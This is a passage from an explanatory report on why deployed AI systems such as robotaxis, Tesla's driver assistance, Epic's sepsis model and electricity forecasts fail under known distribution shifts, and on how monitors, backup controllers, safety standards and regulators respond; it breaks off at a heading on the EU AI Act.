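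Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that such cases are hard because driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. A car may lose sight of the officer, for example, or someone who isn't an officer may wave it through a red light. Either way, the car has to work out what a person wants and whether to obey, which a larger collection of hand signals would not settle. This explanation is plausible, but the news reports don't show what went wrong inside the software.

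### Waymo's overall crash record

These incidents are only part of the evidence on how safely Waymo's cars drive. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the crashes that Waymo has to report to NHTSA with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same cities. They adjusted the human figures for where Waymo's cars drive and for injury crashes that people never report.

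Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 39% to 99%, because serious crashes are rare. The data provide little evidence about deaths alone, because at the average US rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the distance Waymo's cars drove.

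Insurance claims show a similar pattern. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. The study did not rely on police reports, but Waymo employees co-wrote it. More recently, Waymo has claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats without describing the method.

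The crash record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where Waymo collected the data, but it provides much less information about the failures above. The comparison by Kusano and colleagues leaves out freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened. Crash rates also exclude cases where a car passes a school bus or drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone, and no collisions occurred in the school-bus cases or in either series of freeway entries.

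A list of incidents doesn't show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally and drive into closed lanes. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the December recall. But the cars can have a good average over millions of ordinary miles and still perform poorly in a few conditions, just as a conformal predictor can reach its overall target and still fail on most icy roads.

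### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's owner's manuals warn that bright light, fog and heavy rain can impair the cameras the system relies on, so Tesla knew about the shift to poor visibility.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of the system in about 2.4 million cars. It had received reports of four crashes in which cars entered areas with sun glare, fog or airborne dust while the system was on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to know whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. In March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall.

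Poor visibility is a covariate shift because it changes the distribution of the images, but it can also remove information the system needs. If glare completely hides a pedestrian, no model can find them in the image, however much footage of fog or glare its developers collected. The system then has to detect that its view is blocked and either slow the car or hand control to the driver early enough. Here the fallback is the driver, who may not have been paying attention.

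A learned model is more likely to be the cause here than in most of the Waymo cases, because Tesla's system uses neural networks to interpret camera images. But the four crashes that prompted the investigation don't establish the cause or show how often the system fails. Judging how often it fails would require knowing how many miles the cars drove in similar conditions with the system on, and how often human drivers crash in the same glare or fog.

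### A sepsis model in a new hospital

One of the best-known failures outside driving involved a model that estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software, developed the model to work from patients' records and had reported an AUROC between 76% and 83% for telling patients with sepsis from the rest.

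Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that did.

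Developers knew that patients and record-keeping differ between hospitals, so some loss of accuracy was predictable. One possible cause of the drop is a difference in patients, which would be a covariate shift. Another is that Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic. If the same patient counts as a case under only one definition, P(y|x) has changed, and part of the gap would come from how each team measured success. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to analyse and tune the model before using it, and that the study had not allowed for this.

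A model can also score well by detecting what doctors already suspect. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested Epic's model on about 77,000 patients at the same hospital. The model's AUROC was 87% using predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 62% using only those from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, close to guessing, using only those from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Signs that treatment has begun predict sepsis well in the records, but they can't help a doctor who hasn't thought of sepsis yet. The lung model that had learned to detect chest tubes had a similar problem.

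The pandemic caused a much clearer shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the Michigan hospital switched off the Epic model's alerts in April 2020 because too many were false. Many patients had a fever from COVID-19, so a fever was weaker evidence of the bacterial infections that the model had learned to associate with sepsis. This is a concept shift if the model has no input that indicates whether a patient has COVID-19.

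Epic revised the model in 2022, adopting a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Local training deals with stable differences between hospitals, but it would not by itself have prevented the false alarms of April 2020, because no hospital had earlier data on patients with COVID-19.

### Electricity demand in the lockdowns

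Grid operators use models learned from data to forecast electricity demand from the weather, the calendar and recent consumption. When governments closed offices and factories in spring 2020, these forecasts became much less accurate. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) studied the French case in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. On a cold Tuesday morning in late March, demand was lower than at the same date, hour and temperature in an ordinary year because most workplaces were closed. Such a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the quantity it predicts is called concept shift.

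It is debatable whether the French lockdown was a known shift. Nobody had trained a model on a national lockdown, but forecasters knew that demand falls when workplaces close, as on public holidays, and the government announced the lockdown before it began. Forecasters therefore knew when demand would fall, but not by how much.

Obst and colleagues adapted the models with a Kalman filter, which adjusts a model's parameters after each new observation according to the size of the error and how uncertain the parameters are. They also fine-tuned the models on recent data and combined several forecasts, and these methods greatly reduced the errors. The methods could work so quickly because operators measure actual demand continuously, so the correct answers arrive almost at once. For example, if a forecast is 15% too high and each day's correction removes 30% of the remaining error, the error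 falls to about 1.2% within a week.

In *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), Yize Chen, Weiwei Yang and Baosen Zhang instead added data on how much people were moving around, as a measure of how far normal activity had stopped. Because little lockdown data existed for any one place, they trained a shared model on several regions in the United States and Europe. In their simulations, it outperformed conventional forecasts by a factor of more than three. With mobility included, the model's inputs differ between a lockdown morning and an ordinary one, so much of the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. The model can also respond when people go back to work, whereas a model that has only adapted to lower demand must make new errors before it can adjust again.

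## Why do known shift problems keep causing failures?

French grid operators could correct their forecasts within days because they learned the true demand almost at once. Companies that run driverless cars get feedback on rare conditions much more slowly. Slow feedback is one of several reasons a known problem can persist, and most of the incidents described above involve more than one of these reasons.

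### Knowing about a condition without having examples of it

A developer can list "lane closure at night" as a hazard and still have no examples of it to train or test on. If a system fails in a fraction p of its encounters with some condition, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300 this is 4.9%, so after 300 encounters without a failure, a developer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. More generally, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n failure-free trials is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

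The table shows how far a fleet has to drive to collect 300 encounters. It assumes the fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter, the pace reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The last column uses Waymo's total of 270 million driverless miles up to June, as reported in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

| The condition occurs once in | Miles for 300 encounters | Time needed | Encounters in 270 million miles |
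|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 300,000 | 13 hours | 270,000 |
| 100,000 miles | 30 million | 8 weeks | 2,700 |
| 10 million miles | 3 billion | 15 years | 27 |

Ten years ago, driverless cars had not driven enough miles to test the conditions in the middle row adequately. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of test driving would show that driverless cars are safe. Google's 55 cars had then driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, enough to meet a condition in the middle row 13 times. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years of non-stop driving by 100 cars. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded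 that test driving alone could not provide the evidence. Waymo's current fleet drives 275 million miles in about 16 months, but it would still need 44 years to drive 8.8 billion.

All these figures are valid only if the system stays the same while it collects the miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so old miles may come from a different system. The encounters also have to be independent, and 50 cars passing the same closure on one night are closer to one encounter than to 50. Even a failure rate that passes the test can produce regular failures in a large fleet. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year meets a once-in-100,000-miles condition 2,000 times, so a failure rate just under 1% means almost 20 failures a year.

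Simulation can supply many of the missing encounters. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) proposed estimating the probability that a safety measure, such as the time left before a collision, falls below a threshold in ordinary traffic. A developer can simulate a dangerous condition much more often than it occurs and then correct the estimate with importance weights. For example, suppose a lane closure occurs on one real trip in 10,000. If the developer runs 10,000 simulated trips and puts a closure in half of them, there are 5,000 closures to study instead of about one, each with a weight of 0.0002. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. But the same post warns that driving with nobody in the car reveals situations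 that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) identifies the rarity of dangerous events, combined with the huge number of ways driving conditions can vary, as the root cause of the safety problem. Combinations of conditions are even rarer. If a car passes a lane closure every 1,000 miles, a tenth of closures are at night, and a tenth of those are in heavy rain, then the car passes a closure at night in heavy rain once every 100,000 miles.

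Rarity explains Waymo's incidents less well than it might seem, though. Its cars drove into closed freeway lanes 13 times in just over five weeks, so closures can't have been very rare. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo training set of 5.6 million miles of human driving that already included construction zones, road closures and emergency vehicles. A company can also collect rare cases on purpose. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios to the training data helped more than adding random ones.

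### Recognising a condition and responding to it

A car can detect a danger and still respond wrongly, as in the San Antonio flood. One difficulty is that interpreting a scene can take too long. Waymo uses a vision-language model, which can describe and reason about images, to interpret scenes such as a police officer's hand signals. The company found such models too slow for real-time control, so its model only sends hints to a faster system that drives the car. If a hint took two seconds to arrive (an invented figure), a car going 65 mph would travel 58 metres before it could use the hint.

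The right response can also be hard to specify because it depends on what else is happening. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* gives the example of a car that runs a red light because an out-of-control truck is coming up behind it. Whether this is correct depends on how much danger it creates for everyone nearby, which a simple rule against running red lights doesn't account for. Similarly, a car should normally stay out of closed lanes, but swerving into an empty one may be better than a collision. Waymo's cars may have got this balance wrong in May.

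Waymo also has a separate safety system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. The company described this system in August 2026. It may have prevented many other mistakes, but it did not stop Waymo's cars from driving into closed lanes again in October and November.

Some developers would object that recognising and responding are separate only because engineers divide the software that way. If one part of a system detects objects and passes a short list of them to another part that plans the route, details such as the spacing of the cones can be lost. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives this loss of information as a reason to train a single network that goes from camera images to a driving path. Such a network learns to recognise a scene and respond to it together, provided its training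 data contain good responses.

### Fallbacks sized for independent requests

A fallback that asks a person for help is only as good as that person's availability. The average number of busy operators is

cars × length of a request / time between one car's requests

In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each request for help takes an operator 30 seconds. If each car sends a request once every four hours, about two operators are busy on average (800 × 30/14,400 = 1.7). With six operators on duty, fewer than one request in 100 would have to wait, according to a standard queueing formula. If every car sends a request once every ten minutes, there is enough work to occupy 40 operators on average. With only six, a queue would build up as it did in San Francisco, until most of the cars were waiting.

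The queueing formula assumes that requests are independent, which is reasonable when one car needs help with a delivery van and another with a parade. But a power cut makes all the cars request help at once. Such a surge would also barely change the averages that a manager might use to plan staffing, since six hours of it once a year would raise the yearly average from 1.67 busy operators to 1.69.

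Planning for a surge in requests for help is much easier than teaching a car to interpret a new scene. A company can keep extra staff on call, limit the number of cars on the road, or make the cars request help less often, as Waymo did after the San Francisco power cut. Each remedy has a drawback, and the last one requires the car to make more decisions by itself in the conditions where its designers had wanted a human to check. Overloaded operators also don't explain the flood or the school bus failures, in which the cars took the wrong action without waiting for a human.

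### Fixes that cover only the reported cases

After a failure, engineers can replay the recorded cases in simulation and change the software until it handles them. If new software passed all 13 cases behind Waymo's June recall, that would rule out only failure rates above 21%, even if the cases were a random sample of closures. The evidence is weaker than that because the engineers used the same cases to design the fix.

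The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a general form of this problem, and *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies it to AI tests. Every emerald anyone has examined is green, but those observations also fit the rule that emeralds are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, the rules "it stays out of closed lanes" and "it stays out of lanes closed with a full row of upright cones" may both fit every recorded case for a repaired car but differ at the next closure.

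Waymo's closed-lane failures returned after the June update, which may be an example. A better-controlled example is the robots trained on varied demonstrations, whose gains on one benchmark did not carry over to another.

New incidents don't prove that a fix failed. A fix that prevents nine in ten failures would reduce 20 failures a year to two, but the headlines about those two would look much like the earlier ones. More vehicles can also mean more incidents, and Waymo's recalls covered 16% more vehicles in November than in June. To tell a narrow fix from a good but incomplete one, Waymo would need to count the closures its cars passed correctly before and after the update.

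### Good averages and bad conditions

Waymo's safety record has held up as its mileage has grown. According to Sataua, Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles than comparable human drivers would have had. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

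An average like this can hide a dangerous condition. Suppose the cars normally crash 1.28 times per million miles, but ten times as often in a condition that makes up 0.1% of their miles. In that condition they would crash about three times as often as the average human driver, but their overall rate would rise only from 1.28 to 1.29.

The cars' low average crash rate is a serious argument for letting them operate. If they prevent two crashes in three, keeping them off the road until they handle every condition well would cause more crashes than it prevented. But the low average doesn't justify leaving the weak condition alone, because the harm may fall on particular people, such as the workers behind the cones, and because the condition can suddenly become common. If an emergency raised its share from 0.1% to 20% of miles, the overall rate would be 3.6 crashes per million miles, nearly the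 rate for human drivers.

### Expanding into new conditions

Companies cause some shifts themselves by sending their cars to new places or letting them drive faster. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of freeway testing. It issued its June 2026 recall because its cars had been entering closed lanes since April.

Speed changes what a car has to do even when the scene looks the same. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 15 metres to stop from 30 mph and 70 metres from 65 mph. A system that recognises cones 50 metres away can stop in time on a city street but not on a freeway.

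*Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis operate in six metropolitan areas, mostly in small zones, and largely avoid highways. In October 2026, the company said that customers' cars would start driving without supervision in the second quarter of 2027, but only where its robotaxis already operate. This restriction keeps the shift small. In December, however, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected unsupervised driving to work everywhere on Earth in 2027. The cars would then have to handle nearly every shift that drivers anywhere encounter.

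Expansion doesn't always make a system worse. El Español concludes from Waymo's figures that the cars' advantage over human drivers has not shrunk as the company has grown, though it adds that Waymo still has to prove this abroad. Companies also collect examples of new conditions by expanding. Expansion doesn't appear to have contributed to the school-bus failures, which began with a software update on streets where the cars already drove.

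### Why research results don't carry over

Many published methods work under conditions that operators can't provide. Drift detectors need labels quickly, test-time adaptation needs spare computing time, and benchmarks use a fixed test set while the world keeps changing. Pham and colleagues found further obstacles when they considered using existing detectors at Ericsson. The detectors required labels one at a time, at moments that depended on the data, but Ericsson's experts preferred to label many examples in one session, at a time they chose. Some detectors also worked with only one kind of model, and users were reluctant to replace a model they had already optimised for their task.

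Even when two results are sound, they may not support a claim that depends on both. In an example from Reynolds, one study shows that a model does well on a benchmark, another shows that human reviewers catch most of its errors, and a company concludes that the final work will be reliable. That conclusion follows only if the two studies match in what they tested, their cases and conditions, their measure of success, and the period they covered.

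In Reynolds' example from legal research, a model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that uses such a model. If the product misses a decisive court ruling in 20% of cases, the final memos in those cases will still be wrong, because the benchmark didn't test the search for rulings and the lawyers checked only for invented citations.

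The chain can break even when all five descriptions match. If B is a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft and Z the state of the final work after review, then

P(Z|B) = Σ_D P(Z|D, B) P(D|B)

The review study usually gives only P(Z|D), averaged over all systems. This is a safe substitute only if the result of the review is independent of the benchmark score, given the state of the draft. The table shows what can go wrong, using invented figures for two systems with 100 drafts each.

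| | High benchmark score | Low benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 5 | 45 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 2 | 43 |
| Errors left, if reviewers caught 90% of each system's errors | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Errors actually left | 3 | 2 |

Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 errors. But the better system makes mostly subtle errors, which reviewers tend to miss, so its work is worse after review. Driverless cars with remote operators can have the same problem. Even if a car detects dark traffic signals well and its operators handle ordinary requests well, the operators may not answer quickly and correctly in a power cut.

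A company with its own fleet can avoid much of this problem. Reynolds points out that a firm that measures errors in its finished work has direct evidence from the place of use, so it doesn't need the benchmark. Waymo can likewise measure how its cars behave at real closures. The mismatch between research and operations is therefore a better explanation for the limited use of published methods than for the failures of a well-equipped company's cars.

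### The cost of checking

Checking a deployed model costs money even when nothing is wrong. Pham and colleagues found that earlier detectors meant to work with only some labels still required experts to label 5% of the data on average, and sometimes all of it. For a system that receives a million examples a day, 5% is 50,000 labels a day, or about 139 hours of work at ten seconds per label.

Software updates require more testing, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. By the rule of three, rechecking a once-in-100,000-miles condition on the road would take the whole fleet eight weeks, so a company that updated its software every month could not finish before the next update. It has to rely on simulation and on judging which conditions an update could affect. In the school-bus case, developers would have had to recognise that improving predictions of other drivers'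 behaviour could affect whether the cars followed a rule about not blocking buses.

Responsibility for the checks can also be unclear, as in the dispute over Epic's sepsis model. The relevant knowledge is split between the hospital, which knows its own patients, and the supplier, which knows how the model was built. Reynolds notes that evidence about AI systems is often divided between developers and users in this way, so no one sees all of it.

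Cost is a weaker explanation for Waymo, which builds, owns and operates its system. Waymo uses an automated critic to check the millions of miles its cars drive each week for bad driving, and its engineers traced the school-bus fault within weeks of the first known case. The company can afford this monitoring, but monitoring finds a fault only after the new software is on the road.

### Will more data and larger models be enough?

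Developers disagree about which of these problems will disappear as models improve. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes two camps. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, and expect them to learn something like human reasoning. Waymo tried such networks and concluded that they could not meet its safety standard on their own, so it adds detailed maps, laser and radar sensors, and the separate safety check. Both camps use large models but disagree about whether scale is enough.

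The best evidence for scale comes from Waymo's own researchers. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, the largest with 118 million parameters, to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians will move. They then let models of different sizes drive in 30-second simulations with other vehicles that could react. The number of failures fell with the computing power C used in training, approximately as

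failures = a·C⁻ᵇ + K

where a, b and K are positive constants. More computing power makes the first term as small as the developer likes, but K remains. If the first term starts at 60 failures and halves with every tenfold increase in C, and K is 40, the total goes from 100 to 70, 55 and 47.5.

The researchers counted as failures both collisions and driving a much longer or much shorter distance than the human driver had in the same situation, so the result doesn't measure safety alone. The training loss levelled off in a similar way, and Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that the limited data or the simplified description of each scene may be the cause, so K isn't necessarily a limit of the method.

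Naumann and colleagues, mostly at the chip company Nvidia, got a less encouraging result. They trained small end-to-end networks on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving and measured the distance between the predicted and real positions after three seconds. From the fitted curve, they estimated that reducing this error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data, a 3% reduction about 29,000, and a 5% reduction about 273,000. By the same estimate, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7%. That limit is specific to the network, however, and a larger one matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours instead of 8,192.

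In a simulated closed loop, the benefit of more data ended much earlier. The distance the networks drove before leaving the road increased with up to 256 hours of training data and then levelled off at about one kilometre, even though their predictions kept improving. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to the covariate shift that a cloned policy causes through its own mistakes, and recommend adding recovery data, as DAgger does. This doesn't contradict the Waymo study, whose models received a prepared description of the scene and its recent history. Nvidia's models received only current images and the car's own motion, and were tested on simulated images after training on real ones.

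Neither study reports separate failure rates for rare conditions, where known shifts cause trouble. In January 2026, Musk estimated that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla has since passed that figure, and Carscoops reported that an unsupervised version still seemed far off. A commentary on Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, argues that a system learns much more from some miles than from others, so no total can guarantee success. Tesla's experience is some evidence against the case for scale but doesn't refute it, since Musk may have set the number too low.

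The evidence for Waymo's approach is also mixed. Its cars have driven far more miles without a supervising driver than Tesla's, with a good crash record. But even with maps, extra sensors and a safety check, they failed repeatedly in conditions that Waymo knew about. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the company with the longest record, so Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument.

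The two views lead to different predictions. If scale is enough, each larger model should fail less often per encounter in every condition, including ones its developers never worked on, and end-to-end systems should match Waymo's record on the same roads without a separate check. If safety needs a different design, failure rates in rare conditions should level off while average performance keeps improving, and a separate check should still catch dangerous plans as models get larger. To test them, developers would have to publish failures per encounter for a fixed list of conditions over several versions of a system, because total miles and lists of incidents aren't enough to decide between the views.

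Scale would help least with failures that occur outside the driving model. A better model might need help less often, but if a power cut still makes 800 cars send requests for help every ten minutes, the company will need 40 operators.

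## What do safety standards and regulators require, and does it help?

Several of the failures in deployed systems would have happened even with a better model. So safety engineers also restrict the conditions in which a system may operate, and plan what it does when it reaches the limits of those conditions. Standards and laws require both, though often in general terms.

### Leaving the operational design domain

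A driverless car's operational design domain might be city streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not in snow. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites two standards that developers can use to describe such limits, the British PAS 1883 (2020) and the international ISO 34503 (2023). A company's evidence of safety applies only within those limits.

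The operational design domain can differ from what the training data cover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a car built to read European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it but may appear in only a few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the data do cover. Checking the operational design domain would catch only the Chinese sign.

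Some limits are easy to monitor, since a car can measure its speed and compare its position with a map. A limit such as "no flooded roads" is harder to monitor because the car has to recognise a flood, often with the same kind of learned model that the monitor is supposed to protect. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching limit early, so that the system can restrict its operation before operating becomes unsafe.

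*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds of monitor on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operational design domain. The second rejects images whose brightness, saturation, detail or edges are extreme compared with the training images. The third looks for unusual values inside the network. The table shows how often the model was wrong on the images each monitor accepted or rejected, calculated from the paper's results on 2,212 simulated images.

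| Monitor | Images rejected | Model wrong on rejected images | Model wrong on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Unusual network values | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, but rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41%. The model was hardly more likely to be wrong outside the operational design domain than inside it. The monitors were deliberately simple, so better ones might catch more.

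When the researchers degraded the images, the monitor for unusual images caught far more errors, but it also rejected many images the model could handle. In the heaviest fog, it rejected 95% of images even though the model was still right on 71%. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* adds that being right 99% of the time does not make a system safe, and it found little work that verifies these detectors in safety-critical uses.

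### A simple controller in reserve

A monitor can also check directly for danger. In runtime assurance, a simple backup controller takes over when the main controller is about to make an accident unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 fighter. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

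A learned controller can take the pilot's place in this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture. The backup only has to keep the system safe, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that it needn't match the learned controller's abilities.

The decision to switch depends on what the backup could still do. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the backup can keep the system safe from there on. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), a stopped truck is 35 metres ahead, and the backup brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Ten times a second, the monitor goes through these steps:

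1. It calculates where the learned controller's proposed action would lead. If the controller wants to accelerate by 1 metre per second squared, then a tenth of a second later the car will be 33.0 metres from the truck and moving at 20.1 metres per second.
2. It calculates whether the backup could still stop the car from there. Braking distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking rate, so the car would need 20.1²/12 = 33.7 metres.
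3. It allows the action if the distance is sufficient, and otherwise activates the backup. Here the car would be 0.7 metres short, so the backup brakes immediately. It needs 20²/12 = 33.3 metres and has 35.

This works whatever the learned controller outputs, because the monitor allows only actions that lead to a recoverable state, from which the backup can always prevent a collision. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the proof when they change the learned controller.

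But the proof holds only if the monitor has the right distance, the brakes perform as calculated and the switch happens in time. If the sensors miss the truck, the monitor won't brake. If switching takes half a second, the car travels another 10 metres before it brakes. On ice that limits braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres to stop. A monitor still set for 6 would start braking about 35 metres from the truck, and the car would hit it at 36 mph.

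A distribution shift can therefore cause the monitor to fail as well as the model. If engineers assumed icy roads everywhere, the car could go no faster than about 26 mph with a truck 35 metres ahead, even on a dry road. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for switching rules that engineers calculate in advance. Their guarantees depend on an accurate description of the recoverable states, and a restrictive description makes the system overcautious.

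Researchers have relaxed some parts of the design. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during use can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe. If the backup fails to find a new safe plan, the system can follow the last plan that passed the check, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. The traditional design also leaves the backup in control permanently once it takes over, but Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a way to return control to the learned controller and retrain it after it proposes something unsafe.

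False alarms matter here too. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They tested when pilots themselves would pull up, then aimed for the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. This is good evidence that runtime assurance can work, but the system backs up human pilots, not a learned controller. It also has a stored map of the ground, which doesn't move, whereas a car's monitor has to find trucks and cones with its sensors.

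### Why stopping is not always safe

A backup has to end in a state that remains safe. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a ground vehicle can stop in a safe location, while an aeroplane, which can't stop in the air, can fly in circles. On a road, a safe location is hard to find. For example, a driver approaching at 65 mph in fog might first see a car stopped in a freeway lane from 80 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the driver would need 114 metres to stop and would hit the car at about 45 mph.

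Pulling over to the shoulder avoids this, but the car has to change lanes and track the traffic around it. The backup then needs much of the perception and planning it was meant to do without, and it may fail in the same conditions as the learned controller. The right action also depends on the situation. The Waymo car in San Antonio should have stopped before the water, whereas cars that stopped during the San Francisco power cut held up traffic. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites Lee et al. (2024), who found that the timing and manner of stopping after a fault both affected safety.

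The system in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) passes problems that a car can't resolve to a human operator in a control centre. This adds human judgement, but a surge of requests can overload the operators, as it did in San Francisco.

### Standards for driverless cars

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian in glare. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor. Developers who follow ISO 21448 look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from the ones they find, and test for others they haven't thought of. The standard applies to conditions such as floods and closed lanes. But identifying a condition doesn't ensure that the remedy works, as the return of Waymo's closed-lane failures shows.

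UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, calls for developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard lists topics the argument must cover but sets no pass mark for driving performance. It also calls for developers to measure whether the argument's assumptions still hold once the system is in use. For instance, if a safety case assumes that remote operators answer within ten seconds, the company should track actual waiting times, especially during emergencies.

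US federal law requires neither standard. It is hard to tell how many accidents they prevent, because companies that follow them may be more careful in other ways, and prevented failures leave no record.

### Approving updates in advance

A model in a medical device, like one in a driverless car, may need updating after approval. In 2022, the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes and how they will make and test them, and to assess the benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

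Suppose a company sells a model that reads X-rays and expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided that the updated model finds at least 90% of tumours in a fresh test set and does no worse on the old scanners. A plan works well for expected shifts, because the company can specify the data and the test in advance. It helps much less with a shift that nobody expected, such as the effect of COVID-19 on the sepsis model. A plan also can't guarantee that the test set represents the patients the model will be used on.

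### The EU's AI Act

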